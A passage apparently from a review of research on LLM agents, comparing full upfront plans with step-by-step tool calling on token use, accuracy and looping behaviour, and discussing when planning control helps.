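Full plans usually cut input by a factor of two to three, because the model does not have to reread the tool descriptions and the record of the run before every call. GPT-5-mini also wrote less with full plans, since it reasoned once per plan instead of once per call. The paper says Gemini wrote less too, but its figures show Gemini writing more.

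Gemini had low accuracy in the step-by-step condition and also tended to get stuck. It repeated an identical tool call on 35.8 percent of the GraphQ questions, but never did so with full plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the rest of the plan after a failure encourages a model to change its approach. The test may also have disadvantaged step-by-step agents because it did not use the models' built-in format for tool calls. Switching to that format greatly improved o1's results in the study by Cuadron and colleagues.

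These results, like those from the Crafter experiments, favor controlling when an agent plans. In Crafter, planning every few steps worked better than planning at every step. The results here do not show that the control must be learned or that plans must include predicted states. They also depend on the task. For a question about two companies, an agent can work out most of the steps in advance, and a failed lookup is easy to detect. An agent looking for a bug in unfamiliar code may not know its second step until it sees the result of the first, and a search that returns the wrong file would not trigger a new plan.
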